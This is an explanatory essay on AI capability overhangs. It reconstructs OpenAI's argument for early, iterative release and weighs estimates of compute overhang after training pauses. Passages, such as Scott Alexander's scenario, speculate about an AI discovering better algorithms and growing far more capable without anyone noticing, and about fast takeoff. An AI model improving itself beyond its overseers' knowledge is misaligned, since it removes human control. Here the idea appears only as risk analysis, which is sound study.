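# Avoiding capability overhangs as a reason to release AI models early

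## What an overhang is, and the five kinds at issue

In AI, an overhang is unused potential that could make AI much more capable, or its effects on the world much larger, as soon as someone uses it. Idle computer chips can form an overhang, and so can a model that a company has built but not released. The idea matters for policy because some developers cite it as a reason to build or release AI early. OpenAI argued in February 2023 that building powerful AI sooner and releasing it in steps would make its arrival more gradual. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the kind of overhang, and writers have used the word for at least five different things.

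### Compute, algorithms and money

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. *Training* is the process in which computers adjust these numbers while working through enormous amounts of text. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer requests. *Release* is a separate decision by the company to let outsiders use the model, usually through a website or a paid connection for programmers. A company can train a model and run it for its own staff without ever releasing it.

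More computation in training has so far given better models with some regularity. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, took roughly 20,000 times as much computation as training the original GPT of 2018, and the designs of the two hardly differ. People in the field use the word *compute* for the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that goes into such work. Better algorithms also help, because they get more out of each chip. *Effective compute* combines the two:

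effective compute = (money spent ÷ price of computation) × efficiency of the algorithms

Any term on the right side of the formula can change suddenly. A developer can find a richer backer, chips can get cheaper (though usually not overnight), or a researcher can find a method that does the same work with a tenth of the computation. Money can only buy chips that exist, so the formula overstates what a rich developer can do when chips are scarce.

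*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. This rate can be used to roughly convert the size of an overhang into time. Suppose a developer could get ten times as many chips within weeks, and at the same moment learned a method that made each chip ten times as useful. Its effective compute would rise a hundredfold, about two years of growth at the recent pace. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a team that skips the intermediate sizes lacks practice. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, points out that a giant training run goes better if the same team did one a tenth of the size the year before. AI Impacts doesn't know how much better, and nobody else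 seems to have a good number either.

Training a model also takes far more hardware than running it. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips and could run it on about eight. If so, the training chips could then run about 1,250 copies of the model. This ratio grows with model size, because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and developers tend to increase both together. A model three times as large therefore takes about nine times as much computation to train, but only about three times as much to produce each word.

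### Timelines, takeoff and the fear of a jump

Forecasters use *timelines* to mean how long it will take until AI with a given level of capability exists. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and it may be slow or fast, smooth or in jumps. In its textbook, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates a fast takeoff by imagining daily progress as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took OpenAI almost three years.

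Timelines and takeoff can vary independently. Human-level AI might be forty years off and then become superhuman within a week, or it might be five years off and improve over a decade. Someone who thinks the speed of takeoff matters more for safety than its date may therefore want AI sooner if that would make takeoff slower.

The argument for fearing a jump is mostly that it leaves too little time to prepare. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, made this argument in a 2010 blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* ("singularity" was then the usual word for runaway growth in machine intelligence). He argued that if the last missing insight arrives after years of disappointment and machine intelligence then grows explosively, most societies will be unprepared and there will be little time to make the systems docile. Whoever gets there first would also gain a large advantage, and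 so would have a motive to skimp on safety. AI Impacts compares two years of progress spread over two years with two years of no progress followed by the same amount all at once. It considers the gradual version better because safety researchers do their most useful work when current models resemble the dangerous ones, and because governments and auditors need time to react.

Some of the people most worried about AI don't accept that this favours pressing ahead. The website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. It argues that nobody knows how to make an AI that robustly cares about what its designers want, and that a quick succession of ever smarter models does not teach them how. The disagreement is about how much people learn from weaker systems, since a gradual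 climb is worth some lost years only if they learn a lot.

### How the word spread

The argument began as a reply to AI forecasters who were optimistic about hardware. They commonly reasoned that hardware would soon provide cheap processing power beyond that of the human brain, that the software would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would happen if the software were harder to develop.

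Sandberg's post explains the reasoning through two cases. In the first, software is easy and hardware is the limit. The first human-level AI then runs on about the biggest machine its makers can afford, so they have little spare capacity for more copies, and machine intelligence can grow no faster than hardware. In the second, software is the limit. Chips keep getting cheaper for decades after they could support a human-level mind, because nobody knows what program to run on them. When somebody writes the program, there is already enough hardware for a great many copies, or for very fast ones. Sandberg called this a "hardware overhang". In terms of the formula above, the price of computation falls for decades while algorithmic efficiency stays below some threshold, then crosses it.

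Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would be gentler than a late one, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth. As evidence that software might be the limit, he noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He advised anyone who expects a late, sharp breakthrough to work on removing the software limits now, or to speed up another route such as the emulation of human brains. He also suggested slowing Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip density, but doubted that anyone would want to.

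So the idea of speeding up AI research to avoid an overhang is more than twelve years older than OpenAI's statement. But Sandberg proposed inventing the algorithms earlier, and he did not discuss releasing products to the public in his post.

The meaning soon began to drift. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, dates from 2012 or earlier and cites a chapter from that year by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. It defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than older ones, which shifts the emphasis from the amount of hardware to the inefficiency of the software. The entry gives the example of chess computers of the time, which used extra hardware to search deeper in the same way, probably not the best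 use of it. Muehlhauser's later article with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), stays closer to Shulman and Sandberg's meaning. It describes a "computing overhang" as a large amount of cheap computing power already available when the software arrives, after which copies of the new AI soon outnumber people.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the term "hardware overhang" to a wide readership. Bostrom treats the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. An overhang is a place where recalcitrance is low. The notes of an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 6*, list hardware as an example, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. They also list "content", because a smart AI could quickly read the whole internet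 and become much better. According to the group's notes on a later chapter, *Superintelligence 27*, a larger hardware overhang makes the intelligence explosion faster and leaves less chance to respond.

Readers objected at the time. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why a human-level AI that could read at great speed would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the same objection about hardware, arguing that Bostrom's scenario needs researchers who are willing to pass up profits. The objectors were right about content. Developers trained their models on a large part of the public internet when those models were still far below human level, so the content overhang was gone early.

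In 2020 the essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that companies had been passing up profits for some time. It defined an overhang more broadly than Bostrom did, as a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't because no one has realised it is possible. It predicted that GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. This overhang is mainly *spending headroom*, the difference between what developers could quickly spend on compute and what they do spend.

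People then began using the word for abilities inside finished models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explained that a model's average error on text falls along a predictable curve as developers scale it up, but nobody can predict which specific abilities will appear. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and a co-author of the paper, took up the subject in his newsletter two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 310*, discussed a list of 137 abilities, including arithmetic and Swahili proverbs, that language models lack at small scale and show at larger scale. Researchers knew of these only because somebody had built a test for each, and Clark inferred a "capabilities overhang": "today’s models are far more capable than we think". When GPT-4 followed in March 2023, Clark applied the term to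 it too. In the same passage, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, he added that hidden abilities also mean hidden ways to do harm.

Clark's overhang is the extra ability people can get from an existing model, on existing chips, just by finding the right way to ask. For instance, users learned that a model often solves more problems if they tell it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Since the end of 2025, OpenAI has used nearly the same phrase, "capability overhang", for a different gap, the one between what its products can do and what customers do with them.

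### Five gaps

| Gap | What lies unused | What would release it suddenly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute overhang | Chips, or money for chips, that developers could quickly put into AI | A much larger training run, or many copies of a finished model | After GPT-3, one observer thought Google and Facebook could start projects 100 times larger within months. |
| Algorithmic overhang | The gain that existing compute would yield with better methods | Somebody finds or applies the method | A modern chess program on a 1994 home computer matches the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. |
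| Internal-external gap | The lead of a company's best model over the best one it has released | A release, a theft, or heavy use inside the company | OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. |
| Public awareness gap | Abilities that people outside the field do not believe AI has | A product or demonstration that millions see at once | Programmers could use GPT-3 from 2020, but most people first met such a model in ChatGPT. |
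| Adoption gap | Things released models can do and people do not use them for | A convenient product, or a habit that spreads quickly | An office worker has a chatbot that can write spreadsheet macros and still copies the cells by hand. |

The chess example comes from hippke's AI Alignment Forum post *Measuring hardware overhang*. The program is Stockfish and the supercomputer is IBM's Deep Blue, and hippke estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as about a hundred times more compute, or ten years of hardware progress. Neural-network chess programs did worse when hippke scaled them down to slow machines. So some better methods help only on powerful hardware, and a stock of old chips may hold less hidden potential than the Stockfish result suggests.

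Clark's hidden abilities don't fit neatly into one category in the table. While nobody knows the trick that brings an ability out, it belongs to the algorithmic overhang, because a better method would get more from the same model. Once specialists know the trick but the public doesn't, the ability belongs to the awareness gap, and later perhaps to the adoption gap. The kind of jump it can cause changes too. A jump in compute or algorithms can make the world's strongest AI stronger, a jump in awareness changes how voters, investors and governments react to existing AI, and a jump in adoption changes AI's effects on work and daily life.

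### What a release does to each gap

Suppose a company trains a new model on chips that had been idle, without telling anyone. Its compute overhang shrinks because the chips are now in use. Its internal-external gap grows, and so does the public awareness gap, because AI can now do more and outsiders don't know it. Releasing the model closes the internal-external gap, at least until the next training run ends, and narrows the awareness gap to the extent that people try the model or read about it. But the adoption gap widens on the day of release, because the public has access to many new uses of AI that it hasn't yet taken up.

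It is harder to tell whether a release shrinks or enlarges the compute overhang. This overhang is the difference between the compute developers could quickly use and what they do use, and a successful release raises both. AI Impacts describes a feedback loop in which models bring in revenue, revenue and the promise of better models attract investment, and developers spend that investment on larger systems. A popular product can therefore lead developers to use today's spare chips while also funding factories that will make many more.

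Training and releasing a model also have different effects. AI Impacts observes that a company which keeps training but stops releasing can still learn how to build stronger models, and that safety researchers could study those models if the company shared them privately. Preparing society largely requires that many people use the systems, though alarming demonstrations might help. Concern about idle chips is thus a reason to train models sooner, but not a direct reason to release them. If the concern is that the public will be startled, releasing existing models would help without training the next one any earlier.

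## OpenAI's argument, premise by premise

People at OpenAI worried about idle chips years before the company released a product to the public. Paul Christiano ran its language-model alignment team (alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its designers intend) until 2021. In a 2022 online discussion, he recalled that a fairly common argument in the early days was that slower development would lead to a "hardware overhang" and then to explosive scaling.

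In hindsight, Christiano thought the effect was real. Faster progress meant that AI would arrive while it was still expensive, which would slow later progress. He guessed that this benefit mattered more than all the direct safety work that researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly around 2017. But when a reader concluded that OpenAI's early work had made the world safer, he disagreed, because the safety community had also lost time to grow, and he thought that loss was larger than the benefit. He therefore judged the argument wrong overall. These are one person's guesses about what would have happened otherwise, though he had heard the argument at first hand.

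### *Planning for AGI and beyond*

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument public on 24 February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023) set out how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

Most of the essay is about release. OpenAI planned to release successively stronger systems and learn from running them, because it thought a gradual transition to a world with AGI was better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would give people and governments time to see what was happening, adapt the economy, write rules and work out what they want from AI while the stakes were fairly low. Altman wanted to avoid situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been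 wrong, which made it hard to plan without practical experience. He also thought more use of AI would be good, since wide access would spread power and bring in more ideas.

The argument so far doesn't depend on compute, which Altman discusses in a footnote. He compares four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and writes that "many of us" think short timelines with a slow takeoff would be safest. He argues that short timelines seem to make coordination easier, and that they make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

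Altman added the caveat that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and he listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms. Nate Soares read a draft and told Altman that this caveat was too vague to understand. In the published sentence, Altman specified that he meant plans for "continuous deployment", but not how anyone would recognise that a race had become unsafe.

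### The five premises

The footnote is two sentences long and leaves much of the argument unstated. Later in 2023, Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz wrote the strongest case for it they could, though they had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and didn't fully accept its conclusion. With their additions, the argument has five premises.

1. A slower takeoff is safer. Altman wrote this in both the main text and the footnote. Hadshar and Lintz add that the takeoff should also be continuous, since one that lasts ten years could still contain an enormous jump.
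2. Idle compute makes takeoff faster. Altman took this for granted. The reasoning is the one Sandberg gave in 2010, that spare chips can run many copies of a new AI as soon as it exists.
3. Building powerful AI sooner leaves less idle compute. Altman gave no reason for this. Hadshar and Lintz suggest that the supply of compute could jump later, through an advance in chip technology or a sudden inflow of capital. A ban on large training runs would also let unused potential pile up.
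4. Releasing models, and not only building them, helps to close the gaps. This is the subject of Altman's main text. Hadshar and Lintz add that a company which holds a model back may only delay the public's first sight of such a system until a competitor releases one, and the step will look bigger when it comes.
5. Time spent with nearly dangerous systems is worth more than time before them. Altman didn't state this premise, and the case for hurrying fails without it.

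Hadshar and Lintz explain why the fifth premise is necessary. If two worlds have equally slow takeoffs but one takeoff starts ten years later, the later one is better, because people get just as much time during takeoff and ten more years before it. So short timelines aren't desirable in themselves. Hurrying makes sense only if it slows the takeoff, and only if the months gained during takeoff are worth more than the months lost before it.

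The case for building sooner therefore depends on premises 1, 2, 3 and 5, while the case for releasing models that already exist depends only on 1 and 4.

Altman's other reason for short timelines, easier coordination, has nothing to do with overhangs. Hadshar and Lintz support it by describing conditions in 2023. There were only a handful of leading developers, all Western, and most acknowledged the risks. Training also took so much compute that everyone could tell who was doing it. Hadshar and Lintz expected more developers later, and perhaps less careful ones. This is a reason to reach AGI early only if the few early developers actually coordinate.

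Another reconstruction of the argument places the danger in algorithms instead. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander supposes that people can cope with an AI of IQ 200 but not with one of IQ 1,000. If researchers have already found most of the good algorithms when the IQ 200 AI arrives, it can improve only by getting more hardware. That is slow and easy to notice, because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to find $1 billion. If researchers have neglected algorithms, the AI might discover them itself and reach IQ 1,000 without anyone noticing. This argument is about algorithmic overhang, and is closer to Sandberg's advice to remove software limits early than to Altman's footnote. It supports research, which a company could do without releasing anything.

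### Whether a slower takeoff is safer

Most people in this debate accept the first premise, other things being equal. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a slower takeoff gives institutions more warning before they need a solution and makes them more likely to have AI systems under human control that can help find one. The benefit is greatest for dangers that nearly everyone would want to avert if they saw them coming. It is therefore largest for catastrophic risks, smaller for the concentration of power, and smallest for the corruption of human values.

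Continuity also matters because developers hope to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, for example by having GPT-5 help align GPT-6. That could work even in a quick takeoff if no single step is too large, but it could fail in a slow takeoff with a big jump, because the older model would be too weak to check the newer one.

Hadshar and Lintz concede that a slow takeoff also gives more companies and governments time to build powerful AI, so dangerous models end up in more hands than if one laboratory got far ahead. They argue that short timelines partly make up for this because there will still be few leading developers. But that holds only if the rush doesn't attract new competitors.

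The first premise is also an odd reason to go fast now. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a company that wanted gradual change above all would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a Bing chatbot in February, and had GPT-4 nearly ready. Alexander thought nobody could believe that society had even partly adapted to any of them.

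A defender of the footnote can reply that the premise concerns takeoff, which hadn't begun in 2023, so fast progress before takeoff doesn't count against it. The reply is fair, but it doesn't fit well with Altman's main text, where people are supposed to adjust to each system as it comes. If little is lost by giving up the months before takeoff, adaptation during those months can't be worth very much.

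One of Hadshar and Lintz's readers objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology and hardly at all on companies' decisions. Another reader answered by imagining two equally likely worlds. In the first, the technology forces a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and zero if they hurry. In the second, overhangs largely set the pace, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is then 25% if companies hurry and 3% if they hold back.

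The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the rise from 5% to 50%, which the reader made up. If hurrying raised the chance in the second world only from 5% to 6%, the two policies would tie at 3%. The calculation rebuts the claim that companies should ignore overhangs because they may not matter, but it doesn't show how much they matter or whether hurrying reduces them.

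Yudkowsky and Soares give a more specific reason to think that the technology sets the pace. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. Industrialisation and the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level minds were both gradual from the human point of view, but neither gave other animals useful time to adapt. Likewise, an AI that needs a large share of the world's compute might be smart enough to invent algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand faster successors. They think there is a lot of room for such improvement, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human being about as much as a large light bulb. If they are right, using all the chips beforehand wouldn't prevent the jump.

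OpenAI concedes part of this. Altman wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that he expected the final stages to be quick even if the transition started slowly. Hadshar and Lintz, in reply to their reader, agreed that no one can straightforwardly choose a slow takeoff. This leaves the narrower claim that companies have some influence over the early part of takeoff because they decide how much of the existing hardware to use before it starts. The extra time would help mainly if developers and governments used it to prepare for the fast part. Altman also wrote that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

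### What time near the end is worth

Suppose that hurrying does lengthen the takeoff. The trade is then a good one if

months gained later × value of a later month compared with an earlier one > months lost now

In early 2023, Christiano gave the example of losing a year now and getting back half a year later, which breaks even if later time is twice as valuable. He thought later time was significantly more valuable, because investment in safety grows as the danger approaches and the research becomes more useful. He estimated that most of the safety community's work is worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe, although the average gap is smaller. At ten to one, a little over five weeks of extra takeoff would make up for a lost year.

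Even so, Christiano thought that AI progress had probably changed from good to bad for the world around 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. He would have preferred GPT-3 to appear in 2010, since the field might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018 and found further growth harder, because it would already have used up the easy gains and moved to bigger training runs. So he accepted the fifth premise, and had once accepted the trade, but no longer thought it worthwhile in the month Altman was recommending it.

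Astral Codex Ten illustrates why time for safety research would be much more useful later. A safety researcher who studied industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about today's AI. A researcher in 2023 could study how to stop chatbots from using offensive language, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons, because no such system existed.

The field's history partly supports this. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, described how researchers had once expected AGI to come from agents trained from scratch, by trial and error, in a wide range of games. Such agents would have known little about human values. Language models already knew a lot about what people want, which Leike thought made alignment a lot easier. Altman listed the same surprise among the "gifts" the field had received. Safety research designed for game-playing agents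 was therefore partly misdirected. But this shows only that safety research is less useful before anyone knows what kind of system is coming, and by 2023 researchers had language models to study.

Alexander asked some of those researchers, who told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing models and would most like to understand these before the next generation arrived. One said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The premise may therefore have been much stronger when people at OpenAI first discussed it than when Altman published it.

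The losses might also be large. Alexander cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose estimate of when superintelligence would arrive moved from about 2043 to 2031 in roughly a year, cutting the time for alignment research from twenty years to eight. He suspected that forecasters had overreacted, and OpenAI certainly didn't cause the whole shift. But if twelve years had been lost, takeoff would have to last over a year longer to make up for them, even at Christiano's ten-to-one rate. Alexander also doubted that the later benefits would arrive, because they depend on companies becoming cautious just when their products are most lucrative, and on governments reacting sensibly to a crisis.

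Soares raises a different objection, that some research has to happen in sequence. If each step depends on the result of the one before, a thousand people who join in the last year can't replace ten who started a decade earlier. In his comments on Altman's draft, he wrote that if progress in AI capabilities stopped immediately, there would still be many years of alignment work to do. He gave interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, as an example. On this view, the formula above is wrong from the start, because no amount of later time can replace an earlier month.

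In Hadshar and Lintz's version, the answer to this is that researchers will have AI assistants near the end, which could compress years of sequential work. Checking alignment research may be much easier than producing it, so people could rely on assistants that aren't very dangerous. But *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* gives a good reason for doubt: the same assistants can help colleagues elsewhere in the company build stronger AI. An aligned AGI is probably much harder to build than an unaligned one, so it would be surprising if the assistants helped safety research more than capabilities research. In that case, the assistants would make the late months more productive but would also shorten the time left.

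Yudkowsky and Soares go further, denying that a quick succession of models teaches anyone how to make a safe one and calling the idea "practically a non sequitur". They think AI development lacks engineering discipline, because developers grow AIs through training instead of designing their parts. OpenAI's best answer to this kind of objection is in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), which lists methods that had come out of work with stronger models. AI-written critiques had helped people notice flaws in a model's output, GPT-4 was helping with content moderation, and the o1 model's reasoning ability had improved its own alignment. The company also admitted that nobody had yet proved that these methods would work for superintelligence, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would see this second point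 as the main problem with OpenAI's argument.

Some newer evidence favours the fifth premise. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused its staff's use of a new model, built to work on long tasks, after a number of incidents. The company turned the failures into tests, and improving on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. Researchers could hardly have written these tests for an earlier model that never worked long enough to fail in the same way. However, fixing failures that staff had noticed falls short of the discipline Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The lessons also came from use inside OpenAI, so they support the idea that time with strong systems is valuable but give no reason to release those systems to the public.

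### How OpenAI restated the argument

OpenAI no longer cited the compute overhang when it set out its approach again in early March 2025. It said it had once pictured AGI as a single moment when its systems would turn from toys into something that changes the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress comes in a jump, the company reasoned, the only way to practise for it is to treat today's models with more caution than they seem to need, as it did when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. If progress is continuous, learning from the current system is the way to make the next one safe, so deployment helps safety.

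This reverses the 2023 reasoning. In Altman's footnote, building AI early was meant to make a gradual takeoff more likely. In the 2025 statement, gradual progress is already a fact, and step-by-step release follows from it. Anyone who believes progress will be continuous anyway has little need to build AI early to make it so.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the company's account of the past. He said in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed the caution. Fortune (2025) reported his further complaint that the new statement tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The statement does allow for models whose risks outweigh their benefits,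 and suggests testing them in secure settings or limiting them to trusted users. Brundage's concern was the burden of proof. The newer statement also omits the 2023 caveat about an unsafe race.

OpenAI kept the idea that developers might have to slow down together. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, according to *Quotes on OpenAI’s timelines to automated research, safety research, and safety collaborations*, the company imagined a time when the whole world would want to study the situation carefully before AI began to improve itself. A week later, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI asked whether the entire field should slow its development near that point. The unused potential in this document is the adoption gap, the "immense" difference between what AI can do and how most people use it. The document does not mention idle chips.

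Altman again discussed gradual release in his keynote at the India AI Impact Summit, which The Tribune's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) covered on 19 February. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026), he said society needs to use each new level of capability and have time to integrate and understand it. The magazine's account doesn't mention an overhang.

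Two months later, Altman (2026) gave the fullest recent statement of the argument in *Our principles*. He presented iterative deployment as part of "resilience", the ability of society to withstand new risks. His example was models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, against which a single laboratory can't protect everyone. He wrote that society and technology evolve together and that this takes time, and he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going on. These are the first and fourth premises. *Our principles* omits the second and third, which in 2023 had made early development seem safer. Altman discussed compute only to explain that OpenAI was buying "huge amounts" of it, while its revenue was still relatively small, because of a belief in universal prosperity.

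## Unused compute: would building AI sooner leave less of it?

The case for hurrying depends on both the second premise, that idle compute makes takeoff faster, and the third, that building AI sooner leaves less compute idle. Altman's footnote contained no figures for either, so the estimates have to come from other people.

Most of those estimates concern pauses, in which governments ban large training runs for some years and then lift the ban. They also bear on building AI sooner. If a three-year pause would leave a large stock of unused compute and then lead to a jump in capabilities, moving faster should leave a smaller stock and lead to a smaller jump.

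### How large an overhang is

The size of a compute overhang follows from two short formulas:

largest possible run = money available × computation per dollar

compute overhang = largest possible run ÷ largest actual run

AI Impacts measures the overhang in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so if a possible run is 100 times larger than the actual one, the overhang is two. With this unit, the effects of separate causes can be added together. An overhang grows when someone can spend more (spending headroom) or when a dollar buys more computation than it did during the last big run. The number of chips in the world limits both.

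GPT-3 shows how the parts combine. In 2020, *Are we in an AI overhang?* estimated that its training compute cost about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment, so the author thought it plausible that one of them would spend $1 billion on a successor. That would be 200 times as much, which is 2.3 orders of magnitude of headroom from spending alone. The GPT-3 estimate also assumed a price of about $1,000 per petaflop-day (the work of a machine that does a quadrillion calculations a second for a day), while the cheapest gaming cards could in theory do the same work for $25. Chips 40 times cheaper would add another 1.6 orders of magnitude, though the author suspected that practical obstacles would keep anyone from reaching that price.

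In theory the total is nearly four orders of magnitude, but the supply of chips limited a quick jump to about two for one company, and less if its rivals were buying chips too. Training GPT-3 took the equivalent of about 500 data-centre chips for a year, around 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. A run 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales.

Even that jump didn't come quickly. Nine months later, nobody had announced a project close to 100 times the size of GPT-3, and the author conceded that the essay had been "shrill". The author still believed in the headroom but had found it much harder than expected to convince the people with the budgets. Spending headroom can therefore last for years, because it depends on what executives believe. It shrinks when somebody shows them that a bigger model is worth the money, which is probably the best support for the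 idea that building sooner leaves less compute unused.

According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), developing a leading model cost several billion dollars by the spring of 2026. That is about a thousand times the cost of the compute for GPT-3, although the newer figure covers more than one training run. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost of a single model to several trillion dollars, so there must be much less room to increase spending than there was in 2020.

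### Catching up or resuming

How much a pause matters depends on what happens when it ends. AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities. A developer might catch up with the curve it would have followed anyway, or it might resume at its old pace from where it stopped. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a three-year pause means three orders of magnitude of missed growth. If developers catch up, they make all of it at once and the pause delays nothing in the end. If they only resume, there is no jump and everything arrives three years late. For cases in between:

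jump = share recovered × growth missed

lasting delay = (1 − share recovered) × length of the pause

The bigger the jump after a pause, the less lasting time the pause has therefore bought. AI Impacts thinks the real case is somewhere between a big jump with little time gained and a small jump with a lot of time gained, but doesn't know where. The same share also determines whether a leading company that pauses loses its lead.

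A paused developer is unlikely to catch up completely, because it forgoes the revenue, user data and research help that a better model would have brought, and it may lose staff. A jump in capabilities also requires the restriction to end suddenly. AI Impacts suggests that this could happen if a law expired, a court struck it down, or a rival country's progress frightened the government into repealing it. If the limit rose a little every year, developers would use the spare compute gradually. Policies that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas don't build up a stock of unused compute.

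One economic model puts a number on the share. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a laboratory from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so research capacity doubles every year. Suppose the laboratory stops for the first 12 months while its compute keeps growing, and then puts the usual half of it into research. Gan's equation for the finishing date becomes

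2^(finish ÷ 12) = 2^(18 ÷ 12) + 2^(12 ÷ 12) − 1 ≈ 3.83

which gives a finish at about 23.2 months. The climb takes 11 months after the pause instead of 18, and a one-year pause delays the end by only about five months. The laboratory has recovered a little over half of what it missed.

Unused compute makes faster capability growth possible, but the company or a regulator decides whether it happens. Gan points out that after a year's wait, the same laboratory could follow its original schedule with one eighth of its compute and use the rest for safety research or customers. A company with close rivals would find it hard to choose the slower schedule.

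In Gan's model, a year-long pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from an assumed 75%, even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. The laboratory advances faster after the pause, so it spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. The benefit disappears if the pause starts later than about month 13, because the laboratory then waits with a dangerous model already in use. The result also assumes that a step forward is equally dangerous however quickly the laboratory takes it. If danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up could add risk, which Gan identifies as the worry about overhangs. The claim that idle compute is harmful therefore depends on a slower takeoff being safer, and the amount of idle compute can't establish that.

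Unused compute can also undermine a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop, one of which may secretly carry on. A country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it cheats at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheats after two years, because by then it has far more compute. That leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, though cheaper monitoring or verified safety research would extend that.

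### A three-year pause, worked through

Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling throughout, and much larger estimates of the jump come from assuming that everything else keeps growing too. In an online discussion of overhangs, a commenter estimated that the first training run after a three-year pause would be equivalent to one about 32,000 times larger than those before it. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times better than its predecessor at running models, so three more such generations would make a dollar buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computation. The commenter allowed another factor of 64 for better algorithms. Spending on the largest runs had been tripling every year, and the commenter conservatively assumed it would double each year, which adds a factor of eight. Multiplying the three factors, 64 × 64 × 8, gives the total.

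Measured trends give a smaller number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the computation per dollar of the AI chips people bought rose by 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. That is a factor of 3.3 over three years. According to a study that Gan cites, training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or quadrupled each year. If chips contribute a factor of 1.49 a year to that growth, spending contributes about 2.7 a year, or 19 over three years. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, which leaves a factor of 2.5 a year for algorithms, or about 16 over three years. These rates come from different periods, so the split is rough.

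| Growth over three years | Commenter's figures | Recent trends | Only chips improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 64 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 64 | 16 | 1 |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 19 | 1 |
| Combined | about 32,000 | about 1,000 | 3.3 |
| In orders of magnitude | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

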